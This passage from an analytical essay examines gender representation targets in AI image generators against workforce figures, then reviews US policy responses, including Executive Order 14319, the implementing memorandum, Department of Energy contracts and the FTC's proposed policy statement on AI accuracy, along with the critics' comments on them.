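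The argument about sets is also a problem for the labour benchmark, because a generator can match the workforce overall and still regularly give users a set with no women in it. If a generator returns four pictures per request, draws each one independently, and matches a workforce that is 22% women, 37% of users who ask for a civil engineer will see four men. With an even split, only 6% will.

Accuracy in a single picture is also ambiguous. The typical civil engineer is a man, so a generator that always drew the typical case would never draw a woman, and its pictures would be badly wrong as a set. To get the set right, it has to draw a woman about one time in five. An individual picture of a woman engineer therefore can't be called inaccurate, because an accurate generator would sometimes produce it too.

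The wording of a request can still make the image a claim about frequency. "A typical engineer" and "the American engineering workforce" both concern frequency, and a group scene shows a proportion in a single picture. A meeting of ten engineers could include five women, but the same picture would be misleading if captioned "the American engineering workforce".

The view that a generic picture doesn't show how common something is seems partly right, but it is a poor defence of large overshoots. A developer whose image generator depicts 82% of surgeons as women can't defend that figure by saying that each surgeon is plausible, because the developer controls the overall percentage.

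### Search pages, news photographs and invented survey panels

Whether pictures are misleading also depends on what people use them for. A search engine shows many photographs of real people at once, and some users search to find out what a job looks like. Reordering the results can give these users a false impression of who does the job, even though each photograph is genuine. A label such as "showing a balanced selection" would be easy to add and would remove much of that risk.

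News photographs have stricter limits. If a caption says that a picture shows the engineers who repaired a particular bridge, changing anyone's gender would be fabrication, even with a good motive. An editor illustrating an article about engineering careers has much more freedom, and can choose a picture of a woman without implying anything about the workforce. The BBC's 50:50 Project makes a similar distinction by counting only the people whom producers chose.

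An even gender split is hardest to justify when a model invents people for research, because the researcher uses the group as a whole. Suppose a researcher has a language model invent 1,000 civil engineers and answer a survey on their behalf. If 70% of the women and 40% of the men support some policy, a panel with 22% women gives 47% support, while a diversity target of 50% women raises that to a 55% majority. A researcher who knows about the target can correct for it by weighting the answers or specifying each person's gender, so hiding the target does more damage here than the target itself.

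For a single generic illustration, by contrast, most users lose nothing if the engineer is a woman, and they can ask for a man.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The Gemini episode became an argument for federal policy. Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. It attributes these changes to training that put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) ahead of accuracy. It also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI.

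The order, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis". "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

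A request for a 1943 German soldier arguably falls under the first principle, but a request for "an engineer" hardly seeks factual information. Whether a 50:50 target violates the second principle, neutrality, depends on whether the target is an ideological judgment. Google's stated reason, that users want variety, doesn't sound like one, but a wish to correct past exclusion might. The same setting could therefore pass or fail depending on why the developer chose it. The order also lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, specifications or evaluations, so a vendor could keep a target and publish it.

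The order's main example is about pictures, but its rules cover language models. The implementing memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), says only that agencies buying image tools should use its guidance on documentation "where practicable". It also drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

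Neither document specifies what share of women in generated images would count as neutral. Vendors must supply basic documentation, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, and agencies may also ask for results of bias tests. One suggested method compares answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. Comparing "a female engineer" with "a male engineer" this way could reveal unequal treatment, but it wouldn't show who appears when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

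The gap remained when agencies wrote their contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and lets the government withhold payment if they fail to correct violations. It defines bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness but sets no benchmark for measuring it. A contractor whose model made half its engineers women could therefore report either perfect balance or a 28-point excess, depending on the benchmark it chose.

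Critics of the order doubted that anyone could apply it consistently. Allyn (2025), reporting for NPR, quoted the technologist Sahota asking, "What is even politically-driven?" Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI was "unworkable" and that labs would change their speech to suit current politics. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the approach with China's state-driven one.

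### From government purchases to consumer law

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, extended the argument to products anyone can buy. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns the legal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC said in its announcement that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that this could include training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

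According to the privacy lawyer Kevin Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), the proposal is narrower than it sounds because its legal theory covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models produce. A company may build a "woke" chatbot if it doesn't suggest otherwise. But the FTC holds that selling an AI system implies a promise of undistorted output, so a company would need a disclaimer clear enough to change what consumers expect. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* likewise reads the proposal as a call for disclosure, not an outright ban.

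For image generators, the main question would then be whether users know about the target. OpenAI announced its 2022 change in a blog post, but that probably wouldn't alter the expectations of someone who opened the app years later. Those expectations are also unclear. Sim and colleagues surveyed people about what they would like from image generators, which may differ from what they assume they are getting.

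Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when a system pursues aims they wouldn't expect, but argues that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual approach. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objects to the proposal's suggestion that companies could deceive consumers merely by obeying state laws against AI harms.

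In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reject the idea of an accuracy standard. They argue that every model reflects its developers' choices, so there is no unaltered version to return to. An answer can get a particular fact wrong, but they see no clear way to call a generative model's behaviour as a whole accurate, any more than a search engine's. They also argue that the government would be choosing a side, since the FTC's examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity", and that a later administration could use the same power against opposing views.

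The point about unaltered versions is strong, and OpenAI's filters illustrate it. The claim about accuracy goes too far for representation audits, which can measure how much the gender mix in a set of pictures differs from that of the workforce, even if they can't show that the two should match.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes a different objection, that the FTC wrongly treats attempts to reduce bias as making systems less accurate. The objection is right about Stable Diffusion's images of scientists, which showed a far higher proportion of men than there is among real scientists. Correcting this would make the images both more diverse and more accurate. A developer would sacrifice accuracy about the workforce for diversity only by showing a higher proportion of women than the workforce has.
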